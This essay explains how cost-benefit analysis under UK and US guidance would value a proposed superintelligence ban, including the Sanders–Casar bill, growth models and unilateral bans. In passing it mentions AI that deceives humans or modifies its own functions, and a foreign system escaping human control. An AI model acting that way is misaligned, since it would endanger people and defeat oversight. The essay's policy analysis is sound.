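# Valuing the uncertain gains from transformative AI in government cost-benefit analysis of a superintelligence ban

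## How governments weigh a rule before adopting it

Governments use cost-benefit analysis to judge policies such as product standards, pollution limits and railways. They add up a policy's gains and losses in money and compare the result with what would happen without the policy. They publish the figures in an impact assessment, the official document that sets out the expected costs and benefits of a proposed rule or law.

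Cost-benefit analysis works best when past data can help predict a rule's effects. Officials weighing a new seat-belt standard have decades of crash records. They have no comparable records for a national ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. The ban's main cost would be lost economic growth and its main benefit would be avoiding a catastrophe, but neither the growth nor the catastrophe is certain to happen without a ban.

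In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence permanently. It has not become law, and US practice does not require anyone to weigh its full costs against its benefits before Congress votes. The regulation of washing machines is an easier first example of what that weighing would involve.

### A small rule, worked through

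Suppose a government wants every new washing machine to have a valve that shuts off the water when the supply hose bursts. The numbers below are made up, but the steps are the usual ones.

The analyst starts by identifying the problem the rule would solve. It isn't enough that hoses burst, because buyers who think valves are worth having can already pay for them. Economists look for a market failure, some reason why private purchases leave people worse off than they need to be. An obvious candidate here is the damage to the neighbour downstairs, whose ceiling comes down but who had no say in which machine the household upstairs bought. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, notes that US guidance has included this step since 2003.

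The next step is to list the options. The government could require the valve, require a cheap label telling owners to replace the hose every five years, or do nothing.

Analysts measure a policy's costs and benefits against a baseline, which is what they expect to happen if the government does not adopt the policy. Suppose a rule would require valves on a type of machine that sells a million units a year, and makers already fit valves to 400,000 of them and would continue to do so without the rule. The rule would then change only 600,000 machines a year, and an analyst who counted the full million would overstate both the costs and the benefits.

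A valve costs 10 dollars, so fitting one year's worth of machines, 600,000 in all, costs 6 million dollars. Without valves, 300 of their hoses would burst each year, each causing 4,000 dollars of damage. The valves prevent three-quarters of these bursts, which avoids 900,000 dollars of damage a year, or 9 million dollars over the machines' ten-year life.

Those 10 dollars pay for brass and labour that could have made something else. Economists call the value of the best alternative use the opportunity cost. It can be large even when nobody receives a bill. If the engineers who fit the valve had to drop a project that would have cut the machine's electricity use, the lost savings would also count as a cost. (This example assumes they drop no such project.) Most of the cost of a superintelligence ban would also be unbilled, because it would consist of forgone gains, the benefits a country would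 have had under the baseline but loses because of the ban.

The 6 million falls due now and the 9 million arrives over a decade, so the analyst cannot simply subtract one from the other. Discounting reduces each future sum by a yearly percentage, the discount rate, to give its present value, which is what it counts for today. Net present value is the present value of the benefits minus that of the costs:

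$$\text{NPV} = -C + \sum_{t=1}^{10} \frac{B}{(1+r)^t}$$

Here *C* is the $6 million spent at the start, *B* is the $900,000 saved each year and *r* is the discount rate. At 3%, the avoided damage has a present value of $7.68 million, so the rule has a net benefit of $1.68 million. At 7%, the net benefit falls to $0.32 million.

So far the analyst has treated the number of burst hoses as known. Suppose instead that there is a 60% chance that 300 burst a year and a 40% chance that better hoses have already cut the number to 150. The expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability: 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 150 = 240 bursts a year.

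| Bursts a year without the valve | Net present value at 3% (million dollars) | Net present value at 7% (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | +1.68 | +0.32 |
| 150 | −2.16 | −2.84 |
| 240 (expected value) | +0.14 | −0.94 |

The rule now passes at a 3% discount rate and fails at 7%, even though the facts about plumbing are the same. Neither theory of hoses predicts the figure of 240. The rule will either do fairly well or lose more than a third of what it cost. Governments can accept this risk for valves because they adopt hundreds of rules, and the good and bad surprises tend to offset each other. They can't rely on this offsetting for a single very large decision.

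When nobody can put a credible probability on the unknown quantity, the analyst can use break-even analysis, which works out how large that quantity would have to be for benefits to equal costs. At 3% the valve pays for itself if about 234 of the 600,000 hoses would burst each year, or roughly one in 2,560. A minister who doesn't know the true rate may still have a view on whether it is higher or lower than that. Even if the minister has no view, the calculation shows where the disagreement lies.

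Suppose the label costs 50 cents a machine and prevents one burst in ten. It would then cost 300,000 dollars and, with 240 expected bursts, avoid 96,000 dollars of damage a year. At a 3% discount rate, its net present value would be about 0.52 million dollars, compared with 0.14 million for the valve. A rule can therefore have benefits that exceed its costs and still be the wrong choice, so choosing which options to compare matters as much as doing the arithmetic.

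### The guidance in force

British officials use *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's manual for appraisal, which the Treasury last updated on 5 February 2026. Appraisal means assessing the costs, benefits and risks of different ways of reaching a goal that ministers have chosen. Departments must follow the manual when they propose significant public spending, and they should also use it for the impact assessments that new regulation requires. A separate document, the Better Regulation Framework, contains the rules for scrutinising and clearing regulations in England.

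The steps match those in the washing-machine example, with slightly different names. The baseline is "business as usual", which is always shortlisted as the benchmark for the other options. Net present value becomes "net present social value", which counts value to residents of the United Kingdom. The break-even figure is a "switching value". The UK government defines value for money as a "balanced judgement" that also considers risk, the cost to the public sector, who gains and loses, and effects that nobody can price, so officials do not simply pick the option with the best ratio of benefits to costs.

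Some of these instructions have odd effects when the proposal is to ban a technology that does not yet exist. An analyst must drop any option that fails to meet the stated objective before detailed costing begins, so the wording of that objective could affect the result more than the discounting does. Licensing and voluntary standards stay in if the objective is to "reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe", but they may be dropped if it is to "prevent superintelligence", which would leave little to compare with the ban besides business as usual.

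Proposals tend to look too good on paper, so the UK government has analysts correct for optimism bias by raising their estimates of costs and lowering their estimates of benefits. This makes sense when the department proposing a railway also forecasts its passenger numbers. But the cost of a superintelligence ban is the loss of economic gains that people other than the ban's proposers hope for from AI. Automatically raising the estimate of that cost would add to optimism about AI instead of correcting for it.

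When analysts cannot value a policy's benefits in money, the Green Book provides for cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares the policy's costs in money with its benefits in other units. For a ban, the measure might be pounds per percentage point of catastrophe risk removed. Analysts would not have to put a monetary value on a catastrophe, but they would still have to estimate how much the ban reduces the risk.

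In the United States, the main instrument is Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. It requires federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their significant rules and submit those rules for review to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The most important rules, including those with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, need a full analysis. The budget office's instructions for this analysis are in Circular A-4.

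The budget office first issued Circular A-4 in 2003, and Cordes describes it as a durable framework that has served through six presidential administrations. On 9 November 2023, the Biden administration published a revision more than 90 pages long. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025), the revision applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from 1 January 2025. It lowered the default discount rate, allowed analysts to give extra weight to gains and losses of poorer people, and in some cases recommended counting effects on people abroad.

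The budget office rescinded the revision early in 2025, soon after its second start date, and restored the 2003 text, which is now in force. Febrizio and colleagues date this to February and Cordes to January. The dates most likely differ because President Trump ordered the change in Executive Order 14192, which he signed on 31 January, and the budget office carried it out afterwards.

For a ban on superintelligence, the most important part of the restoration is its geographic scope. Under the 2003 text, as Cordes quotes it, the analysis should focus on effects on "citizens and residents of the United States", with effects abroad reported separately. An AI catastrophe would probably affect other countries too, so an American analyst following the circular would leave most of the world's possible losses out of the headline figure. A British analyst counting value to UK residents would leave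 out even more.

An order of February 2025 extended White House regulatory review to independent agencies, which had long been outside it, according to *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* (Graham and Noe 2026). Graham and Noe, who both worked at OIRA under President George W. Bush and are enthusiastic about the office, also describe court rulings that make weighing costs close to a legal duty. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that no regulation is "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good. Graham and Noe interpret the rulings to mean that agencies must now consider costs and benefits unless the statute behind the rule forbids it. They add that the method is not inherently for or against regulation.

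### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 3 September 2026), when the text was still "forthcoming". They introduced it on 23 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate. An analyst would have to cost its several measures separately.

The first is the permanent ban on building or deploying superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a system would count as superintelligence if it beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. "Most" sets a lower bar than the usual definition of superintelligence, which requires AI to surpass the best humans at virtually everything. The sponsors, Sanders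 and Casar, set the bar lower still in their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which described systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The wording of the definition affects how much useful AI the ban covers, and so how much a country gives up.

The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which its sponsors define as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The largest models have exceeded that level since about 2023. Stan writes that the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. An analyst would therefore have to estimate the cost of a delay whose length depends on how fast the department can hire. After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have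 to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The bill also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the operative text, under which nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of six listed traits. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. In their press release, the sponsors say that today's models automate research, so on Reason's reading the bill would outlaw systems that leading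 companies already run.

That reading is hostile, but it is hard to fault on the quoted words, and it would change the assessment a great deal. The cost of banning only future superintelligence is entirely a forecast, but if the ban also covers current models, part of the cost is in company accounts today, and an analyst could start with actual revenue and users. Casar seems to want the narrower ban. He told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and Roll Call reports his excitement about possible "medical breakthroughs". The assessment should also include those breakthroughs, whether or not the bill would ban the systems behind them.

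Violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases. On the day the bill was introduced, Cappelletti (2026), in the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it has not passed when that Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to introduce a new bill, which may be narrower. In an interview released on 11 November and quoted by Reason, Casar favoured a "skinny bill" in the new Congress against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and thought it might attract Republican support.

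### Who would have to do the sums

Executive Order 12866 and Circular A-4 bind agencies but not Congress, which can pass a ban on superintelligence without estimating what the country would gain or lose.

Congress has its own analysts at the Congressional Budget Office, a nonpartisan agency that estimates how a bill would change federal spending and revenue, normally once a full committee has approved it. Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995, the office also reports whether a bill's direct costs to states or private firms would pass a set threshold in any of the first five years. For the Sanders–Casar bill, this analysis would cover the new department's budget and at least some of what AI companies would spend to comply, but not the value of a drug that AI might have discovered in 2040 or of a lower chance of catastrophe. The office's ordinary estimates also hold the size of the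 economy fixed, so they would leave out slower economic growth, the largest cost that opponents of a ban have in mind.

In Britain, by contrast, a ban introduced as a government bill would normally come with an impact assessment, and the independent Regulatory Policy Committee would comment on the assessment's quality. Members of Parliament would then have a numerical estimate of the ban's effects, however uncertain. A backbencher's bill could reach the floor without an assessment.

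In the United States, the circular would apply only after enactment, when the new department wrote its rules on charters, development plans and approvals. Those rules could easily exceed the $100 million threshold, and companies could challenge them in court for ignoring costs. The permanent ban and the initial pause would take effect without such rules. American officials might therefore analyze the department's rules carefully without ever analyzing the ban itself.

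How far that happened would depend on what they compared the rules with. If they took the Act as given, they would count only the effects of the details the department had chosen itself, and would leave out the lost growth. If they compared the rules with a world without the Act, they would count the whole cost of the ban. Febrizio and colleagues note that the 2023 circular let agencies use either starting point. The 2003 text also allows both, but favours the world without the statute when a rule mostly restates what Congress has already required.

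## What a ban is compared with

To assess the ban itself, an analyst has to describe the world without it. For the washing machines, the analyst needed only the number that already had valves, which was 400,000. For superintelligence, the analyst has to forecast whether AI companies would succeed, what people would gain if they did, and what other governments would do in the meantime.

The UK government's general advice to officials is that business as usual should include what people, companies and public bodies would do anyway. Officials should also separate deadweight, the outcomes that would occur without the policy, from additionality, the outcomes that occur because of it. If a ban leaves today's AI models legal, the growth those models bring is deadweight, because it would occur with or without the ban.

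The government also warns that overestimating the costs and risks of business as usual makes intervention look too attractive, and that underestimating them does the reverse. This advice is harder to apply to a ban on superintelligence, because the potential growth and the potential catastrophe would come from the same technology. An analyst who expects that technology soon should raise their estimates of both the costs and the benefits of the ban. Assuming an early date for the growth and a late date for the danger would make the analysis inconsistent.

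### Breaking down the forgone gain

Much of the growth at stake would come from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The expected gain that a country forgoes in a given year is the product of three numbers:

$$\text{Forgone gain}_t = p_t \times (Y_t^{\text{free}} - Y_t^{\text{permitted}}) \times s$$

Here *p* is the chance that transformative AI would have arrived by year *t* without the ban. The bracketed term is the gap between the country's income with transformative AI and its income with only the AI that the ban permits. *s* is the share of that gap the country loses, which is less than 100% if it can import some of the gains from abroad.

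Suppose a country's income today is 100. In 2045 it would be 250 with transformative AI and 150 with permitted AI. These numbers are invented, and every row of the table uses the same forecast of 250.

| Assumption | Chance by 2045 | Gap | Share lost | Forgone income in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40% | 100 | 100% | 40 |
| Transformative AI is unlikely | 10% | 100 | 100% | 10 |
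| Transformative AI is likely | 80% | 100 | 100% | 80 |
| Permitted AI raises income to 200 | 40% | 50 | 100% | 20 |
| Other countries continue | 40% | 100 | 60% | 24 |
| Unlikely, with good permitted AI and imports | 10% | 50 | 60% | 3 |

The answer ranges from 3 to 80 even though nobody has changed the forecast for an economy with transformative AI.

Experts disagree widely about how likely transformative AI is to arrive. Economists surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave a 14% chance to a "rapid progress" world in 2030, where AI outperforms all software engineers and creates game-changing technologies on its own. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, has a median date of late 2028 for the full automation of AI research, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026),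 an 80,000 Hours podcast interview. These forecasts concern different events, and neither gives the chance of transformative AI by 2045. An analyst needs a probability for every year of the assessment.

The gap also depends on when transformative AI arrives. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it arrives in 2030, which would make the gap 200 by 2045, and a 20% chance that it arrives in 2044, which would make the gap only 10. The expected loss in 2045 is then 42. An analyst who instead assumed a 40% chance of arrival at the midpoint, 2037, and a gap of 60 would get 24. It is safer to calculate the loss for each possible date and then take the average, weighted by probability.

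Published growth scenarios can overstate the loss from a ban if they compare advanced AI with little or no AI. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, output is 32% higher by 2030, but a ban would forgo only the part of such a gain that permitted AI could not supply, which may be much smaller. Semafor, a news outlet, argues that current models could drive years of growth even if work on more advanced ones stopped today, provided companies build enough data centres.

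If transformative AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, nobody enjoys the growth in those cases, so the forgone gain in the starting case is 36, not 40. An analyst who credits the ban with preventing the catastrophe and also counts the full 40 as a cost overstates that cost by including income for people who would be dead.

British officials would face a further difficulty, because the UK government tells them not to consider changes in gross domestic product when they compare options. Its reasons are that most proposals are too small to affect the whole economy noticeably and that nobody can credibly estimate the difference. A ban on superintelligence would not be too small, but its effect on gross domestic product may well be impossible to estimate credibly.

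### Permanent, temporary and partial bans

People often use "ban" for policies with very different costs. A permanent ban gives up the gains in every year after the technology would have arrived, while a temporary halt gives them up only for the length of the delay. A partial ban outlaws only some systems.

Suppose transformative AI would arrive at the end of year 5 and raise income by the same amount every year afterwards. Over 60 years, a ten-year delay would cost ten years of that extra income, and a permanent ban would cost 55. But the UK government's standard period for assessing a regulation is ten years, and over that period both policies would cost five years of extra income, so the most important difference between them would not appear in the assessment. Officials can agree a different period with the Treasury when a proposal has significant effects beyond 60 years. In the United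 States, the since-rescinded 2023 version of Circular A-4 told agencies to continue the analysis until it captured all the costs and benefits, as Febrizio and colleagues explain.

The example treats transformative AI as a single jump in income. If AI raised the growth rate instead, a country that started ten years late would stay ten years behind, and the income it lost each year would keep growing.

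The halt may also last longer than planned. If it has an 80% chance of ending after ten years and a 20% chance of never ending, the expected loss over 60 years is 19 years of extra income, nearly double the loss from a delay sure to last ten years. A ban meant to be permanent may instead end early, because a later legislature can repeal it.

In July, the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project published the most detailed recent proposal for a temporary halt, *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026). The group offers its year-by-year scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the six authors, including Kokotajlo, want a verified deal among all the major powers.

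Plan A allows AI development to continue for part of the decade. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the stages. In the early 2030s, the two governments raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s, they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on making more capable AI safe. If that work fails, the pause can continue indefinitely, so Plan A also has some chance of becoming a permanent ban.

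Plan A's slowdown and the path it is compared with have to come from the same view of what AI can do. Under the slowdown, countries still allow themselves to double their output once a year. Five years at that limit would make an economy 32 times as large, while five years of ordinary growth at 2.5% would make it 1.13 times as large. An analyst who took the first figure from Plan A and the second from a government forecast would conclude that halting AI makes a country 28 times richer. Alexander accepts that his argument depends on his view of AI, writing that he is wrong about everything if the world is heading only for some useful AI inventions in the 2040s.

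Kokotajlo does not expect Plan A to remove all the danger either. In the podcast interview, he put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt it. An assessment should therefore credit the halt only with the amount by which it reduces the risk. That amount depends partly on what people learn during the delay, because if they learn nothing, the halt may only postpone the danger.

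The cost of a partial ban depends on how much the AI systems that remain legal can do. RAND compared a "Tool World", in which specialised AI systems help people work, with an "Agent World", in which AI systems act on their own and may reach general intelligence. Its simulations for 2025 to 2045 suggest that the economy could grow 3.8 percentage points a year faster in the Agent World than in the Tool World. RAND presents both worlds as stylised scenarios, but comparing them is more relevant to a partial ban than comparing AI with no AI.

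Under a partial ban, companies could also move engineers and computer chips from forbidden systems to legal ones, which would then improve faster than they would have without the ban. The analyst should include that improvement in the permitted path and ask whether it brings back some of the risk.

The Sanders–Casar bill could fall anywhere along this range. On Reason's reading, it would outlaw models that companies already run. If losing those models cut the country's income in 2045 from 150 to 120, the analyst would add the full 30 to the 40 in the starting case, for a total of 70. The analyst would not reduce the 30 to reflect the chance that transformative AI never arrives, because the country would lose it either way. Casar has suggested a narrower bill against AI that designs better AI, which might keep today's models legal and avoid that cost.

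### Acting alone

A country that bans superintelligence while others continue can still gain from some of what the others invent. It could buy drugs that foreign AI discovered, import cheaper machines and read published research. How much it gains depends on whether the ban covers use as well as development. The Sanders–Casar bill would cover both, so Americans could buy the products of a foreign superintelligence but could not run one. A country that banned only development could also buy foreign AI services.

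The country would also remain exposed to much of the risk, because the harm from a foreign system that escaped human control would not be confined to the country that built it. The ban's costs and benefits are therefore both smaller, but not necessarily by the same proportion. The next table continues the starting case, again with invented numbers, including a 5% chance of catastrophe without any ban.

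| Who stops | Forgone income in 2045 | Risk removed (percentage points) | Income forgone per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country | 40 | 4 | 10 |
| United States, and others slow down | 32 | 2 | 16 |
| United States, and others continue | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| Britain, and others continue | 24 | 0.1 | 240 |

In this example, acting alone costs the United States less than joining a worldwide ban, but it is much worse value. It is worse value still for Britain, because a country with a small share of the world's advanced AI development can do little to reduce the risk by stopping its own. The result could be different with other numbers. For example, even a small cut in risk might be cheap for a country that could import nearly all the gains.

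The effects of a US ban depend heavily on how China would respond. A common argument against acting alone is that China would continue its research and gain a dangerous strategic advantage. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. He wants the US to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. If he is right, an American ban would remove more risk, but the US would also forgo more of AI's gains because there would be fewer foreign advances to import.

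Falling behind a rival is also a cost, even for a country that is getting richer. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, one economy grows at 150% a year and another at 100%, and after ten years the first has grown about nine times as much. The UK government considers effects on national security generally impossible to express in money, so a British assessment would probably describe this loss in words. An international deal would not entirely remove the loss. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes such a deal, accepts that the United States would give up its lead and that industry and financial markets would bear costs.

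### Whose gains and losses count

The results also depend on which people the analyst counts. If a ban lowers the chance that everyone on Earth dies by one percentage point, it prevents about 83 million expected deaths worldwide, including 3.4 million in the United States and 0.7 million in Britain.

Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the main American analysis would use the 3.4 million. The 2023 version kept effects on US citizens and residents as the usual focus but let agencies count foreigners living abroad in certain contexts. According to the accounting firm KPMG, one such context was a rule that regulates an externality (harm to people outside a transaction) because of its global effects. A ban meant to prevent a worldwide catastrophe would seem to qualify. Agencies that used the global count also had to estimate effects on Americans separately where reasonably possible.

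A British analysis would use the 0.7 million and leave out visitors and potential residents. Officials may sometimes include people living abroad, such as service personnel posted overseas, and they count the effects of foreign aid on the countries that receive it. Neither exception would let them count deaths among the rest of the world's population in an AI catastrophe.

Counting effects worldwide instead of only in the United States raises the costs of a ban as well as its benefits, because people in other countries may also lose economic growth. The number of deaths prevented rises about 24-fold. The United States has roughly a quarter of the world's income, so if a worldwide ban reduced incomes in the same proportion everywhere, the forgone gain would rise only about fourfold. The ratio of benefits to costs would then be about six times higher if the analyst gave every life the same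 value. If the analyst valued lives in proportion to average income in each country, the ratio would stay about the same.

Even if a government counts only deaths among its own residents, 3.4 million expected deaths would be an extraordinary figure in a regulatory analysis. But if every government counts this way, each might find that a ban would do its own residents more harm than good, even when all countries would be better off if they all stopped developing superintelligence. A government that counts losses abroad may encourage others to do the same, which would benefit its own residents. An analyst who claims that benefit has to estimate whether other countries would join the ban and comply with it.

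## Estimating the growth a country would forgo

No country has had transformative AI, so economists can't measure from past data how much richer it would make one. Instead, they take models that fit past growth, change what machines can do in them, and calculate the effect on income. Their results range from growth barely faster than today's to explosive growth, often put at 30% a year or more.

### How AI enters a growth model

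In a standard model, a country's output depends on its workers, its capital (such as machines and buildings) and its technology (ideas about how to use them). Each additional machine adds less output than the last, because there are fewer workers to run each one. Income per person keeps rising only if people keep finding new ideas.

AI could loosen both limits. If it can do workers' tasks, a firm can expand its workforce by buying computer chips. If it can do research, the supply of ideas no longer depends on the number of human researchers. Trammell and Korinek reviewed economic models of both kinds and found that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough alone.

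A lot depends on whether ideas get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a standard equation for this, which in terms of growth rates is:

$$\frac{\dot Q}{Q} = \bar q \times \frac{R^{\lambda}}{Q^{1-\phi}}$$

*Q* is the stock of ideas, and the left-hand side is its growth rate. *R* is research effort, λ is how much extra effort helps, φ is how much existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones, and *q̄* is a constant that fits the equation to the data. Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1 and φ to −2, following work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on past research productivity. That makes the bottom of the fraction *Q*³, so when the stock of ideas doubles, the same research effort produces an eighth of the growth rate.

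| Research effort each time ideas double | Growth rate of ideas |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | Falls to one-eighth |
| Rises 4 times | Halves |
| Rises 8 times | Stays the same |
| Rises 16 times | Doubles |

A country can't keep multiplying its human researchers by eight. If their number grows by 1% a year, the growth of ideas levels off at a third of 1% a year. At that rate, the extra researchers just offset the extra difficulty of finding new ideas.

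With AI, a country can buy research effort. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a fixed share of output funds research, so growth accelerates without limit if a doubling of ideas eventually raises output more than eightfold, because each round of discovery then funds a bigger one. They calculate that a doubling of ideas eventually raises income per person about sevenfold, just under the threshold, if machines keep improving as they have in American business since 1950, and about seventyfold if all machines improve as fast as computers have.

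In the first case, annual growth rises slowly from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. In the second, growth nears 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is physically impossible, so the model stops being usable at that date.

### Tasks that stay slow

Even in the fast case, the explosion takes about forty years. Jones and Tonetti attribute the delay to "weak links", tasks that hold back everything else. Getting the drawings instantly doesn't help a builder finish a house much sooner if the bricklayers work at the same pace as before.

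To show how strong this effect could be, they suppose that machines do one group of tasks with infinite productivity while everything else stays the same. The economy then grows by this factor:

$$\frac{Y_{\text{after}}}{Y_{\text{before}}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Here *s* is the group's share of GDP, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. σ is below 1 when every task is essential. The table gives the size of the economy afterwards as a multiple of its size before.

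| Tasks done perfectly by machines | Share of GDP | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Everything except 5% | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, at which unlimited cognitive labour would raise a country's income by only about a fifth. But at a σ of 0.75, the same labour would more than triple income. Nobody has measured σ in an economy where machines can do most of the work.

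Jones and Tonetti also estimated that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. A ban that leaves existing AI legal but blocks its spread to new tasks would resemble this scenario. The estimate is shaky because they measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call "heroic", and because the loss falls to 57% when σ is 0.1.

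Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect transformative AI to remove the weak links by enabling machines to do every essential task. Production would then no longer depend on human labour, and a country could grow simply by accumulating more machines. Growth could rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, historically 20–30% a year. They assume that energy and other hardware keep up.

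Other economists find that growth can be explosive even with bottlenecks. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors that feed one another, while higher output also funds more research. When they automate all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors in a simple simulation, output approaches infinity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti expect it to spread slowly, which explains most of the gap between six years and forty.

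Economists also disagree about the returns to research on AI itself. One measure is the number of times AI software doubles in performance when the total research effort behind it doubles. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that if this number is below one, progress slows because each round of progress adds less research effort than the next round needs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. If those returns lasted and nothing else got in the way, fully automated research would make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. Possible obstacles include shortages of data, of human labour for the steps AI can't do, and of computing power for experiments, all of which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds to its model.

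These returns affect how much growth a country would forgo under the narrower bill Casar has suggested, against AI that designs better AI. The country would forgo less if the returns are below one, because AI's self-improvement would have slowed down anyway, but it could forgo a great deal if they are well above one. Even then, AI that improves ten times faster does not make a country ten times richer, because slow tasks in the rest of the economy limit the gains from its discoveries.

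Weak links also affect when a ban's costs and benefits arrive. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that the large gains come only once machines do the vast majority of tasks, while automating a single task may be enough to cause harm. For example, an AI that excels at software engineering and little else could help someone hack the financial system. An analyst could therefore have good reason to expect the danger before the growth, provided both dates come from the same view of AI.

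### The RAND estimate

RAND's comparison of a Tool World with an Agent World comes closest to estimating the economic value of the choice a ban presents. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) makes this comparison using a growth model with one addition, a stock of computing equipment that can run AI workers.

In Tool World, AI only helps human researchers, raising each one's output of ideas by 10% to 90%. In Agent World, AI systems also produce goods and do research on their own. Each agent does the work of one to ten people in production and up to 20 in research. The number of agents depends on the share of GDP spent on computing equipment (0.3% to 10%), the number of agents a unit of computing can run, and the price of computing, which falls 15% a year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 level. A "takeoff", when agents can start to help create more agents, happens at some point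 between 2026 and 2030.

Nobody knows the right values, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, with each run covering 2025 to 2045 and using a new combination of values drawn from the ranges.

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean growth a year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median growth a year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

The growth gap is skewed upward across runs, with a mean of 3.8 percentage points and a median of 2.6. In about 2% of runs, Agent World fell slightly behind because its agents were few and inefficient, while in others it grew more than 10 points a year faster.

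Compounding makes the spread of outcomes even more lopsided. Agent World's output in 2045 is on average 3.55 times Tool World's, but an economy growing at the median 4.6% would be only about 1.65 times as large as one growing at 2.0%. A few runs can account for much of the gap between these ratios. Sytsma reports that Agent World was several orders of magnitude larger in some runs, and a single run in which it was 1,000 times larger adds 1 to the average of 1,000 runs. Expected values depend on means, so if an analyst used 3.55 in a cost-benefit analysis, the ban's estimated cost would come largely from a few runs with extremely high output.

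The number of agents per unit of computing explains more of the variation than anything else, and its range spans a factor of 1,000. The share of researchers who are agents also matters. Growth barely improves if that share is below a quarter, but the lead over Tool World reaches tens of percentage points a year by 2045 if it is 90% or more. In this model, a country whose laws allowed AI agents but kept most research for humans would forgo nearly all of the gain.

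Sytsma then used a break-even analysis to calculate how much Tool World's other advantages, such as safety, would have to be worth to make up for its lower output. The answer depends on the elasticity of marginal utility (μ), which in Sytsma's formula represents both how much the decision-maker dislikes risk and how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.

| Elasticity of marginal utility (μ) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
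|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boost Tool World would need | 23% | 21% | 18% | 14% | 10% |
| Value in multiples of 2025 GDP | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

These are one-off totals in present value. More cautious planners require less because much of Agent World's advantage comes from its most favorable runs, which they give little weight. Sytsma calls even the requirement of 1.2 times GDP, or roughly $32 trillion for the United States, a low bar for a policy that might prevent human extinction.

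The required benefit is low partly because Sytsma uses a discount rate of 8% and stops counting in 2045, just as the gap between the two economies is widening. When Sytsma let the gap in growth continue forever, the required benefit rose to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP. The formula for this calculation gives a finite answer only if the discount rate is higher than the growth rate, so it cannot value the fastest-growing runs.

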